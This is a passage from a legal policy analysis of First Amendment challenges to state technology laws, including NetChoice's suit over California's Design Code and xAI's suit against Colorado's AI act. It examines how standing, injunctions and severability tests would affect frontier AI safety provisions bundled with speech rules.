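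| E. It has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music or celebrities | Possibly content |
| F. The company's own research shows that children are a significant part of its audience | Audience data |

Freeman agreed with NetChoice. She relied on *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a town's sign code was content-based because it treated political, ideological and event signs differently. California relied instead on *City of Austin* (2022). Austin's sign code had stricter rules for signs that advertised something located elsewhere, and the Court considered it content-neutral even though an official had to read a sign to apply it. Freeman answered that the Austin code distinguished signs only by location, while the Design Code singled out material likely to attract children.

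California made Freeman's decision easier. It argued that strict scrutiny did not apply but did not try to show that the act would pass, and it named no application of the act that did not involve speech. Freeman acknowledged that judges disagreed about what to do after finding a coverage definition content-based. A Texas judge had also made that finding but had then tested each provision separately. Freeman tested the duties together and held that they would probably all fail. In case she was wrong, she also ruled on seven provisions individually.

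On appeal, California pointed to companies that have little to do with publishing. Children can use Lyft or Waymo for rides, StubHub for tickets and Venmo for payments. If enough children use a service, the company meets indicator B or F without any review of its content. The argument worked because the panel, like NetChoice, read the definition to require only one indicator. The act would therefore cover a ride service with many teenage customers even if nothing in its app was designed to appeal to them. Because the definition did not raise the same First Amendment problem in every application, NetChoice could not skip the comparison that *Moody* requires.

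The panel accepted that many children may not use ride services, and noted that the record contained no evidence either way. The lack of evidence hurt NetChoice because the challenger has to show what a law covers, and NetChoice had concentrated on companies that publish content. The panel also rejected a simpler version of the argument, that the definition burdens speech because it subjects a company to the act's duties. It reasoned that a company with that complaint should challenge the duties.

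NetChoice cited seven district court decisions that had applied strict scrutiny to a whole statute because of its coverage definition. They concerned social media laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Mississippi, Ohio, Texas (two decisions) and Utah. The panel distinguished all seven because each law targeted social media and separated one type of speech from another. Mississippi's law, for example, covered services for "social interaction" but not services for news, sports, commerce or video games. Only the Ohio judge had considered a definition based on a young audience, and he had not thought that part content-based.

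Other challengers can still use NetChoice's theory. The panel left open whether indicators about cartoons and celebrities are content-based, and whether a content-based definition could ever invalidate a whole act. Three months later, two Sixth Circuit judges applied strict scrutiny to Ohio's law for a similar reason. NetChoice's suit against Vermont may produce a ruling from another part of the country, since Sugue reports that Vermont's design code also makes websites assess whether minors are likely to use them.

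A company can avoid surveying a whole industry by bringing an as-applied challenge, which is easier to prove but does much less damage to a statute. NetChoice added as-applied claims to its complaint but gave them one sentence in its motion, and Freeman denied an injunction on them. The Daily Journal (2025) reports that Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits against SB 976, California's law on addictive feeds, in November 2025, after the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice lacked standing to sue on their behalf.

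### The notice-and-cure clause

As enacted, the Design Code required the attorney general to notify a business of any violation of the act and give it 90 days to fix the problem before suing, if the business had substantially complied with the duties on risk reports. Nobody claimed that this notice-and-cure clause violated the First Amendment, but a court blocked it in 2024 because it referred to the risk reports and made no grammatical sense without them.

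NetChoice argued that the rest of the act had to fall with it. In 2023 Freeman had compared the grace period to a condition the state must meet before enforcing anything. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. A business can show a child a tracking signal whether or not it has written a risk report or would get 90 days to correct a mistake. In 2025 Freeman accepted that the remaining rules could function on their own.

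The remaining question was whether the legislature would have adopted the rest of the act alone, which California courts call volitional separability. Freeman could not "say with confidence" that it would have. She found the bill's history persuasive. The version of June 30, 2022, had no grace period, and the Senate Appropriations Committee put it in the suspense file, where bills wait for a later decision. An amendment on August 11 added a grace period of 45 days, and another on August 22 extended it to 90. The bill passed only after these changes. Its co-author, Assemblymember Wicks, had highlighted the grace period when she presented the final version to the Assembly. The act also had no severability clause.

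The Ninth Circuit thought the history was weaker evidence than that. The August amendments also changed the rules on age estimation and dark patterns, and they exempted broadband, telecommunications and physical products. Any of these changes might explain why the bill advanced, and NetChoice had not shown that the grace period was the reason. The panel thought Freeman might have given too little weight to the act's stated purpose of putting children's privacy and safety first. It also doubted NetChoice's claim that the act would be a "punitive, strict liability regime" without a grace period, because the penalties are for negligent or intentional violations.

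The panel held that the record was insufficient to decide whether the act can survive without the clause, and told Freeman to reconsider. The two courts differed largely on what to do when nobody knows what the legislature would have done. Freeman blocked the act because she was not sure lawmakers would have passed it without the grace period. The Ninth Circuit lifted the block because NetChoice had not shown that they would have refused. The appeals court's approach suits a preliminary injunction, since the party asking for one has to show that it will probably win. It leaves open what happens at final judgment, when the parties may have better evidence.

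### What the injunction still covers

California still cannot enforce the risk-report duties, and the grace period is gone. The 2026 ruling kept the block on five other rules because they were too vague. Four limit how businesses use children's data, and the fifth bans dark patterns. One of the data rules bars a business from using a child's information in a way it has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. The panel could not tell whether lost sleep or hurt feelings would count. The other data rules use the phrase "best interests of children". Family courts apply a similar standard to one child at a time, with detailed evidence about that child, while a website would have to apply it to every child who might visit.

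Freeman has to reconsider the coverage definition, severability and the rule on age estimation. The panel thought she had assumed too quickly that estimating ages would restrict content or require businesses to collect more data. The state had offered evidence of methods that need no new data, and a business can skip the estimate by giving every user the protections meant for children.

The age rule also shows how an invalid provision can expose a neighboring one to challenge when the two share a term. The rule requires a business to estimate ages with a certainty appropriate to the risks of its "data management practices". The blocked section on risk reports uses the same phrase and ties it partly to harmful content. The panel wrote that if the phrase means the same thing in both places, NetChoice may have a reasonable argument that the age rule also regulates speech.

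The ruling is unclear about one other rule, which requires businesses to enforce their own published policies. Freeman had blocked it, and the panel noted that it was not at issue in the appeal. But the panel's final order kept the injunction only for the five vague rules and vacated "the remainder".

Both sides welcomed parts of the ruling. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California’s Kids Code Once Again* (2026) concludes that most of the law is effectively unconstitutional. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) emphasizes that the court reversed most of the injunction and criticized NetChoice's broad challenges. NetChoice did well on the provisions it attacked one by one but badly on the two arguments that would have blocked the whole act. Those two arguments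 matter most for a statute that combines frontier AI rules with rules on speech.

Shortly after the ruling, Holland & Knight (2026) did not know whether NetChoice would renew its challenge. The firm noted that the state had agreed to temporarily stay enforcement last time, so the act might remain unenforced for a while. NetChoice has said it looks forward to making a full showing and striking the act down permanently, but as of July 2026 its case timeline had no entry after the March ruling.

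### Coverage by computing power and revenue

The argument that a law's coverage definition depends on content fits frontier provisions poorly. An official can apply the computing and revenue thresholds in Connecticut and Illinois using a training log and an income statement, without considering what the model writes. The Design Code also had a revenue threshold, but NetChoice's argument about content did not rely on it.

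A developer could still argue that such a definition singles out companies whose product is speech. The Ninth Circuit first asks whether a law has the inevitable effect of singling out those engaged in expression. But a developer that won this point would most likely get only intermediate scrutiny, because the definition doesn't depend on what anyone says. The panel's answer to NetChoice would also apply, so a developer that objects to publishing a safety framework should challenge that duty directly.

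*Moody* protects frontier provisions less than it protected the Design Code. A frontier law covers only a few developers, who would all write the same kinds of documents, so a challenger could realistically describe every application of the law. If a court found that one developer's risk summary was an unconstitutional compelled opinion, it would probably reach the same conclusion about the others, as the Ninth Circuit did with the Design Code's risk reports.

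The Ninth Circuit wrote in 2024 that a state cannot insulate a provision from a facial challenge by bundling it with others that raise no First Amendment issue, so putting frontier provisions in a bigger statute does not protect them. In 2026 the court required NetChoice to satisfy *Moody* separately for each provision it challenged. Treating provisions separately also helps frontier provisions in a mixed statute, because the unconstitutional applications of a chatbot rule should not count against a whistleblower rule.

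The 2024 opinion also gives some support to requirements for frontier risk reports. The panel objected to making businesses report on the risk that children would see disfavored speech, but it wrote that requiring reports on certain other risks of their services "might not create a problem".

The rule on published policies is less encouraging, because Illinois can similarly fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. Freeman thought the Design Code's rule would burden companies' editorial judgment and give officials too much discretion. For example, an official might disagree with the New York Times about what "respectful language" means in the newspaper's policy. Decisions about securing model weights are not editorial judgments, but the concern about discretion could still apply if a framework promised only "appropriate" safeguards. A developer can reduce that uncertainty by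 writing a more specific framework.

The coverage-definition argument is a greater threat to frontier provisions when they share a definition with speech rules. Suppose the invented Safe Models Act applied both its catastrophe plan and its dieting ban to "AI services that appeal to teenagers". A judge who followed Freeman's reasoning could find this phrase content-based and apply strict scrutiny to the catastrophe plan too. The drafters could avoid the problem by giving each section its own definition.

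A shared duty is harder to fix than a shared definition. Representative Didech's Illinois proposal, for example, put public safety and child protection in a single plan. If the child-protection part required opinions about harmful content, it would resemble the Design Code's risk reports. A court would then have to divide one duty rather than delete a section.

### Shared enforcement clauses

Legislators could more easily recreate the notice-and-cure dispute by accident, because one enforcement section can apply to a whole act. Suppose Section 3 of the Safe Models Act gave companies 90 days to fix any violation, but only if they were complying with the dieting ban. If a court struck down the ban, Section 3 would become invalid too. Developers could still write a catastrophe plan, but they would lose their grace period and could argue that the legislature never meant to fine them without warning.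 If the grace period did not depend on the dieting ban, it would survive and developers could not make that argument.

Challengers could also point to how a mixed statute passed. Suppose a frontier bill stalled by itself and became law only after its sponsors added popular rules on children and chatbots. If a court later struck down those rules, a challenger could argue that the legislature had already shown it did not want the frontier provisions alone. NetChoice made a similar argument from the version of the Design Code with no grace period. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the challenger would need evidence beyond the order of events that the bill passed because of the rules on children. Sponsors might supply that evidence themselves while trying to win votes. Freeman considered what Wicks told the Assembly about the grace period but gave little weight to what she had said in an interview.

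## Who sues, what do they ask for, and can a suit stop a statute without a ruling?

In April 2026, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the state's AI act while xAI challenged it in court. By mid-November, no judge had ruled on whether the act was constitutional. A similar agreement could stop enforcement of frontier AI rules in a statute that also regulates speech. A severability clause would not protect those rules, because it applies only after a court has held part of the statute invalid.

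How much of a statute a lawsuit threatens depends partly on who brings it.

### Who the challengers are

Christopher Kohls, the satirist in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and the Babylon Bee sued because they wanted to publish jokes about politicians. Nonprofit law firms represented them, so a satirist can defeat a statute without a corporate budget. But a rule on how AI developers report dangerous incidents doesn't apply to satirists, and they have no reason to care about it.

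Trade associations can challenge a wider range of provisions. NetChoice's members include Google and Meta, which run social platforms and also develop AI models. An association may sue for its members if at least one of them could sue by itself, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members don't have to take part individually. NetChoice could therefore challenge a chatbot rule and a duty to publish a safety framework in one complaint. Disagreement within the industry, like that over Illinois's SB 315, may deter it from suing, since an association will hesitate to challenge a law that its own members wanted.

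Elon Musk's xAI has fewer people to consult. It develops the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, so rules for developers and rules for platforms can both injure it. X and xAI have challenged at least six state laws since 2023, three in California, two in Minnesota and one in Colorado. Their motives go beyond the cost of compliance. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Colorado, accuses the state of trying to force its views on racial justice into Grok. None of the six is a frontier AI law, although one such law, California's SB 53, has applied to large developers since January. Still, a statute with both kinds of rules would give xAI more to challenge than almost anyone else.

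The federal government objects to many state AI laws as a matter of policy. An executive order of December 11, 2025, called for an AI Litigation Task Force "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with federal policy, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department created the task force on January 9, 2026. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* describes a memo under which lawyers from several of the department's senior offices would consult David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, on which laws to challenge. A separate task force, which the department announced in November 2026, coordinates its own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

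The department could in principle challenge both the frontier provisions and the speech rules. But it can't claim that a state has violated the department's own freedom of speech, so it needs either a different legal ground or a private plaintiff to support.

### What they have asked courts to block

| Suit | Challenger | What the act covers | What the challenger attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Bonta* (AB 2839) | Satirist | Deceptive election media | Whole act |
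| Suit against Hawaii's Act 191 | Satirical site and a resident | Deceptive election media | Whole act |
| *Kohls v. Ellison* | Satirist and a legislator | Election deepfakes and sexual deepfakes | Election section |
| *NetChoice v. Yost* | Trade association | Ohio's state budget | Social media section |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (Design Code) | Trade association | Children's privacy and website design | Whole act |
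| *xAI v. Bonta* (AB 2013) | Developer | Training data summaries | Whole act |
| *xAI v. Weiser* | Developer | Algorithmic discrimination | Whole act, with an injunction for xAI only |
| *xAI v. Ellison* | Developer | AI "nudification" | Whole act, with an injunction for xAI only |

Six of these eight suits challenged an entire act, but each of those acts dealt with one subject. The Ohio and Minnesota acts also covered other subjects, and the challengers did not contest those provisions.

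These two suits are some evidence that plaintiffs can challenge a single section and often will. They are weak evidence about mixed statutes, because there are only two and neither plaintiff had anything to gain from a broader suit. NetChoice's members had no complaint about the rest of Ohio's budget, and a judge would have been very unlikely to block a state's spending over a rule on teenagers' accounts. By contrast, a company that runs a chatbot and trains a frontier model might want to be free of both sets of rules.

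California's Design Code may be a better comparison, since its duties all fell on the same businesses. NetChoice asked the court to block the whole law, including rules it never attacked individually. xAI took a similar approach in Colorado. It argued that nearly all of the act's requirements depended on the definition of "algorithmic discrimination", so the same defect affected the disclosures and risk assessments as well as the central duty to prevent discrimination.

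How much of an act a challenger attacks therefore seems to depend on how much of it burdens that challenger. If so, combining frontier AI rules with speech rules adds little risk when they apply to different companies, and more when one company has to obey them all. Eight suits are too few to establish this, especially since none of the acts contained a frontier AI provision.

### Standing for each provision

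A plaintiff challenging a provision must show that the provision itself injures it, and an injury from another section of the same act is not enough. In *DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* (2006), taxpayers in Toledo, Ohio, challenged a local tax exemption and a state tax credit. They argued that if they had standing to challenge the exemption, a court could consider the credit too. The Supreme Court disagreed and repeated that standing is not "dispensed in gross".

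Connecticut's whistleblower section governs how frontier developers treat their employees. It does not regulate people who make parody videos, so a satirist suing over a deepfake rule in the same act ordinarily could not challenge the whistleblower section as well.

If the satirist defeats the deepfake rule, he or she might then argue that the court must strike down the whistleblower section too. *Printz v. United States* (1997) is a good precedent for a state opposing that argument. Two sheriffs challenged a federal law that made local police run background checks on handgun buyers. The Court struck down that duty but declined to decide whether related rules for gun dealers could stay in force without it, because no dealer or buyer was a party. On that reasoning, a court should leave the whistleblower section for a case that a developer brings.

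Judges have not always been so restrained. In 2012, the Supreme Court upheld most of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, but four dissenting justices would have struck down all of it, including minor provisions that did not affect any of the plaintiffs.

### *California v. Texas* and standing through inseverability

Suppose a frontier developer trains a very large model but doesn't offer a chatbot to the public. The dieting ban in the invented Safe Models Act doesn't apply to this company, so it can't challenge the ban directly, but it does have to publish a catastrophe plan. The company could argue that the ban is unconstitutional, that the plan requirement can't be separated from the ban, and that the burden of writing the plan therefore gives it standing. Lawyers call this theory standing through inseverability.

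*Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987) shows how the argument works. A federal law made airlines give hiring preference to workers whom other carriers had laid off. The airlines objected to that duty, but the constitutional defect was in a separate clause that let one house of Congress veto the hiring program's regulations. They argued that because the veto was invalid, the duty was too. The Court decided their case, but they lost because it found the veto severable.

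The Court could have ruled on the theory directly in *California v. Texas* (2021) but did not. The Affordable Care Act had required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. Congress reduced the penalty to zero in 2017. Texas and other states then argued that the requirement had become unconstitutional and that the rest of the act could not stand without it. They claimed to be injured by costs such as those of filling in forms about their employees' coverage.

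Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for seven justices, held that the states lacked standing because other provisions required the forms and nobody could enforce the insurance requirement. He declined to consider the theory of standing through inseverability because the plaintiffs had not argued it in the lower courts. Justice Clarence Thomas joined him but wrote separately that the theory might support standing in some cases. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, accepted the theory in dissent and would have let the states sue.

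Because the theory remains open, a developer could try it against a mixed statute. It would have to persuade the court to adopt the theory, then show that the speech rule was unconstitutional and that the legislature would not have wanted the frontier provision alone. The last step is the hardest, especially if the act has a severability clause. xAI often wouldn't need the theory to challenge the speech rule, since it runs a chatbot and a platform, but it would still have to prove that the frontier provision couldn't be separated from that rule.

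### How Colorado's AI act ended

Colorado's SB 24-205 required developers, and businesses that used their systems for decisions such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Both had to disclose risks, and the businesses also had to write impact assessments. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and a violation could cost $20,000.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the act took effect. Its First Amendment argument relied on an exception in the act for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The company said that Colorado was thereby favoring one side of a political dispute and would make it alter Grok's answers to match. It also argued that the act was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado, burdened interstate commerce and violated equal protection.

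On April 24 the United States asked to join the case, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never before intervened in a challenge to state regulation of AI. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while excusing some deliberate ones. The department did not take up xAI's speech claim.

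Also on April 24, xAI, the Justice Department and Attorney General Phil Weiser asked the court to pause the case, saying the legislature might soon amend or replace the act. StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026) quotes Weiser's statement in the motion that he did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it.

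Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's two-page *Minute Order* (2026) does not rule on the constitutional questions. It requires xAI to request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. It also bars the attorney general from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that request. Colorado can't punish those violations even after that period ends.

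The legislature then passed SB 26-189, which replaced the old act on May 14 and requires companies to comply from January 1, 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law is narrower (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026) than the old one, which never took effect.

xAI's lawsuit is still pending, although the act it challenged has been replaced. The pause extends to any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, which appears to include SB 26-189. Colorado published draft rules in October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, expected the final version only shortly before January 1. If that is right, xAI may not have to file its motion until late January, and the state would then have to wait for a ruling. The docket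 in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such motion by mid-November. Jena Griswold, who was elected in November to succeed Weiser as attorney general (Law360, *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*), may well have to decide how hard to fight the suit.

### What the suit caused

The court approved an arrangement that the state had accepted, and the department's announcement of its intervention doesn't mention the AI Litigation Task Force. An article for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) therefore overstates the result when it counts the case as the task force's first win and states that the court fully blocked enforcement.

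Colorado's politicians had been trying to change the act for almost two years, but xAI's suit produced the pause by giving Weiser a reason to promise a court that he would not enforce it. His promise also covered a law that the legislature had not yet written.

The suit probably played a smaller part in the repeal. xAI describes much of the earlier pressure in its complaint. Governor Jared Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed the act in May 2024, and a month later he, Weiser and the sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. Weiser called the act "really problematic" that August. In a special session the same month, the legislature only moved the starting date, from February to June 30, 2026. Polis's working group delivered a draft replacement in March 2026, several weeks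 before xAI sued.

The suit arguably deserves some credit too. Two attempts to rewrite the act had failed, and when xAI sued, no one had introduced a bill to carry out the working group's draft. Rocky Mountain Voice reported that the replacement still had no bill number with 16 days left in the session. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the law firm Jenner & Block said the federal intervention might spur new efforts to amend the act. But lawmakers also faced the end of the session and the act's June 30 start date, either of which could explain the rush. The replacement would probably have passed without the suit, though perhaps later.

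Colorado's attorney general had criticized the act himself and was an unusually reluctant defender of it, but New York's has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. An official who wants a frontier law to work is less likely to give up enforcement two weeks after a complaint.

Colorado's order still shows a risk for mixed statutes, because it covers violations of "SB24-205", meaning the entire act. Jenner & Block describes the state as agreeing not to enforce the act against xAI, but the order isn't limited to xAI. If a state signed the same terms in a suit over a chatbot rule, it would also give up enforcing any frontier provision in the act, even though nobody had challenged that provision. The state can easily avoid this by listing the sections it agrees to pause.

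The attorney general's promise not to enforce Colorado's act stopped all enforcement because the act gave private citizens no right to sue. If a statute lets a whistleblower sue an employer directly, an agreement between the attorney general and a developer would not take that right away.

### Federal help for private challengers

The Justice Department could join xAI's case so quickly because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives it a right to intervene in equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. That law would be of little use against a typical frontier provision, such as a duty to report the theft of a model's weights, because such a provision doesn't treat people differently by race or sex.

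The department would then have to bring its own suit, perhaps arguing that the state was regulating interstate commerce or that federal law overrode the state's. The Washington Legal Foundation article, which favors a national AI standard, points out that such suits are slow, deal with one law at a time and are harder to win without a private plaintiff. Even when the department has a right to intervene, its standing may be in question. In an appeal over an Illinois law, S.B. 2930, the Justice Department had to argue that the United States suffers an injury whenever it meets the conditions of the 1964 act.

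A statement of interest, which gives the court the government's views without making it a party, is easier to file. The Justice Department filed one in August 2026 to support xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI nudification (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026; Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota still refused the injunction on September 4, and xAI appealed the same day.

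### Injunctions after *Trump v. CASA*

Until recently, a single plaintiff could often persuade a federal judge to stop a government from enforcing a law against anyone. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that these universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given the federal courts. A judge may order what is needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief, and other people may benefit only incidentally. The case was about President Trump's order on birthright citizenship, but the reasoning concerns the powers of federal courts, so it also applies to suits against state officials.

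In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the 2024 injunction protected everyone, but the judgment two months after *CASA* protected only the plaintiffs. Not all judges have narrowed relief this way; the Hawaii injunction, for example, was broader.

For a frontier provision, the effect of *CASA* depends on the plaintiff. If xAI won an injunction by itself, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to comply. Exempting only the developer that most disliked the rule is an odd result for a safety law, but much better than losing the rule altogether. An association can obtain protection for its members. Since perhaps a dozen companies meet the Illinois thresholds, an association that represented most of them could get nearly the same result as a universal injunction. *CASA* also left class actions available, but a class has to be too large for its members to sue together conveniently, and a dozen developers would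 probably be too few.

*CASA* limits injunctions but does not change the effect of precedent. If an appeals court held that a state may not require risk summaries, federal trial courts in that region would have to follow the ruling in the next developer's case. *CASA* also does not stop a state from promising more than a judge could order, as California did in its agreement on AB 2655. In its Colorado complaint, xAI asked for an injunction protecting only itself. A bank that used Grok to screen loan applicants would still have had its own duties under the act. The agreed pause is not limited to xAI, so xAI got a broader result without a ruling than it had asked for.

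### What delay costs

Colorado enacted its first AI law in May 2024. On the present schedule, more than two and a half years will pass before companies have to comply with any version of it, and the state may have to wait longer to enforce it. The injunctions against California's Design Code caused a similar delay.

Such delays do more damage to a frontier provision than to many speech rules. A health warning on social media that starts two years late can still inform everyone who sees it afterward. A safety framework is most useful before a developer releases a model, and a developer may release several models in two years. Incident reports lose much of their value with time. If someone stole a model's weights during a pause, the state might never learn of it, and under terms like Colorado's it could not later fine the developer for failing to report the theft.

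A statute's technical thresholds may also become outdated during a long case. A threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations covers a small group of companies today. By the time the case ends, it may cover many more, or miss dangerous models that developers have learned to train with less computing. A legislature can update the number, but lawmakers may be reluctant to reopen a statute that is still in court.

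One reason for patience is that companies dislike building a compliance system for a law that may change, and Crenshaw asked Colorado for at least twelve months after the final rules. Another is that a pause doesn't prevent developers from taking precautions voluntarily, and some publish safety frameworks. But voluntary compliance helps least with the developer most determined to avoid the rule.

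## How do courts decide what survives when part of a statute falls?

A federal court that strikes down part of a state law must apply that state's rules to decide whether the rest survives. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this principle in *Leavitt v. Jane L.* (1996). One section of a Utah statute restricted abortions up to 20 weeks of pregnancy, and another set tighter limits after that. A trial judge held the first section unconstitutional and kept the second. The appeals court struck down both, reasoning that lawmakers who wanted to ban nearly all abortions would have preferred no ban to a ban on only the late ones.

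The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It pointed out that when a legislature passes A and B together, it always wants both, so losing A always frustrates its plan. If that were a reason to strike down B, no court could ever keep part of a statute. With A gone, the only choice left is between B and nothing. Utah's legislature had also stated in the statute that it would have passed each provision even if others were unconstitutional.

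The dissenters thought the Court should not spend its time correcting a lower court's reading of state law; they did not argue that federal law applied. The Court seldom does this, so a federal appeals court's reading will usually be final unless that court refers the question to the state's highest court. Because the rules differ between states, a mixed statute that would survive in one state could fall in another.

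### California

A California court first looks for a severability clause, which creates a presumption in favor of keeping the valid parts. The invalid provision must then be "grammatically, functionally, and volitionally separable" from the rest, a phrase from *Calfarm Insurance Co. v. Deukmejian* (1989). The California Supreme Court explained these three requirements in *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos* (2011).

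Suppose the invented Safe Models Act now has a Section 3, in addition to the catastrophe plan in Section 1 and the dieting ban in Section 2. Section 3 creates an office to read the plans and funds it with fines collected under the ban. Suppose also that a court strikes down Section 2.

A provision is grammatically separable if a judge can delete the invalid words and leave a coherent text. A judge could easily delete Section 2. Deletion would be harder if the act instead had a single sentence banning chatbot answers "harmful to health". That sentence could cover both nerve gas recipes and diets, and it has no words about diets alone that a judge could delete.

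Functional separability depends on whether the remainder is complete in itself. Developers can publish their plans whether or not the dieting ban survives. Without the ban, the office would lose its income from fines, but the legislature could fund it another way, and the duty to publish doesn't depend on the office. The duty might not be separable if no plan could take effect until the office had approved it.

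Volitional separability, the step in dispute in the Design Code case, depends on whether the legislature would have adopted the rest of the statute without the invalid part. The legislature probably would have wanted catastrophe plans with or without a rule on diets, because neither section helps achieve the other's purpose.

*Matosantos* shows how much a well-drafted clause can matter at this last step. In 2011 California passed two bills on redevelopment agencies, local bodies that used part of the property tax to rebuild run-down areas. One bill dissolved the agencies. The other let an agency survive if its city or county made payments, which would have totaled $1.7 billion statewide in the first year. The agencies' association sued, and the court held that the payment scheme violated the state constitution. The association argued that the dissolution bill had to fall too, because legislators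 had treated the bills as a package and some had wanted to reform the agencies, not end them.

The California Supreme Court accepted that legislators preferred both bills to one, but asked whether they would have preferred the dissolution bill alone to neither. The payment bill had a clause stating that dissolution should go ahead even if the payment scheme was invalid. The court treated the clause as conclusive because it addressed that exact question. The association had sued to protect its members, but all of them were dissolved, without the option of paying to continue operating.

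A law can fail California's severability test, though. In its 2026 ruling on the Design Code, the Ninth Circuit cited two cases in which courts had refused to sever. After the U.S. Supreme Court found a First Amendment problem with San Diego's ban on most billboards, California's highest court declined in 1982 to keep a narrower version, which would have been "less effective in achieving the city's goals". In 2013 a federal court refused to sever part of a Costa Mesa ordinance on behavior at council meetings, because what remained would no longer have prohibited the speech the city wanted to prohibit.

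In both cases the remaining rule would have served the same goal as the original, but less well. A catastrophe plan works just as well without a dieting ban, so these precedents would not help a challenger much against a frontier provision. They would help more against a second speech rule in the same act, such as a ban on chatbots recommending weight-loss drugs.

### New York

New York's test comes from a tax case, *People ex rel. Alpha Portland Cement Co. v. Knapp* (1920). The company, a New Jersey corporation, objected that New York taxed the interest on its bonds but left out the bonds themselves when calculating how much of the company's property was in the state. Judge Benjamin Cardozo agreed that the formula was unconstitutional for this company. He kept the tax but let the company subtract $32,407 in interest from its income.

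Cardozo asked whether lawmakers who had foreseen the problem "would have wished the statute to be enforced with the invalid part exscinded" (cut out) or would have rejected all of it. He thought judges should answer pragmatically, by considering how the law would work "if the knife is laid to the branch instead of at the roots". He thought it unbelievable that a legislature willing to impose a tax that included bond interest would have chosen no tax over one that left the interest out.

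Only two of Cardozo's six colleagues joined his opinion, but New York's highest court now uses his test. Garcia applied it in *People v. Viviani* (2021) to a law that created a special prosecutor for the abuse of vulnerable people in state-run or state-licensed facilities. The court held that the legislature could not give an appointed official powers that belong to elected district attorneys. It struck down the power to prosecute but kept the office's other functions, including helping district attorneys, because lawmakers would have wanted to preserve as much protection as possible. The valid and invalid parts were in the same section of the statute.

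The state had asked the court to save the power to prosecute by reading in a requirement that the local district attorney consent. Garcia refused because the text contained no such requirement and suggested the opposite. New York judges may therefore remove an invalid part of a statute but will not add a condition that contradicts what the legislature wrote. California's courts have somewhat more freedom to adjust a law. In *Matosantos*, the court extended several of the dissolution bill's deadlines by four months because litigation had made them impossible to meet.

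New York's approach also lets a court strike an invalid amendment and keep the original law. Part of the cement company's problem came from a 1918 amendment to a 1917 law, and Cardozo removed the amendment and restored the original wording. If New York added a chatbot rule to the RAISE Act and a court struck it down, the same reasoning would leave the act as it was before.

### Connecticut and Illinois

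In Connecticut, one severability clause covers every act the legislature passes. Under section 1-3 of the General Statutes, the invalidity of one provision "shall not affect other provisions or applications of such act". Despite this wording, the state's courts treat the clause as a presumption. According to the case notes the General Assembly publishes with the section, a challenger must show that the invalid part is "so mutually connected and dependent" on the rest that lawmakers meant them to stand or fall together. The evidence must also justify a belief that the legislature would not have adopted the rest without the invalid part.

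The presumption also applies to a rule that is valid for one class of people and invalid for another, so a judge could keep a chatbot rule for most companies and stop the state from enforcing it against, say, a newspaper. The leading case, *State v. Menillo* (1976), concerned whether Connecticut could enforce an abortion ban against people who were not doctors after the Supreme Court had limited such bans.

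Illinois has a similar general clause in its Statute on Statutes (5 ILCS 70/1.31). It preserves provisions and applications that "can be given effect without" the invalid one, "unless otherwise provided by the Act". Illinois courts ask whether the remainder is complete and can operate independently, and whether the legislature would have passed it without the invalid part.

The Illinois presumption can be overcome even for a large statute. In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court held unconstitutional several central parts of a 1995 act on personal-injury suits, including a cap on damages for pain and suffering. It struck down the whole act because it did not think the legislature would have passed what was left. Those provisions were all part of one effort to limit lawsuits, whereas lawmakers who want developers to report stolen model weights have a reason to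 keep that duty even if a rule on chatbots fails.

### Where the answers could differ

The four tests would usually give the same result for a statute that puts its AI rules and speech rules in separate sections. Their differences matter more when the drafting is careless or the legislature's intent is unclear. The table shows how courts in each state would probably treat a duty to publish a catastrophe plan after a speech rule in the same statute is struck down.

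| Situation | California | New York | Connecticut | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sections, no clause in the act, unclear history | Uncertain; depends on evidence of intent | Plan probably survives | Plan survives unless the challenger proves dependence | Plan probably survives |
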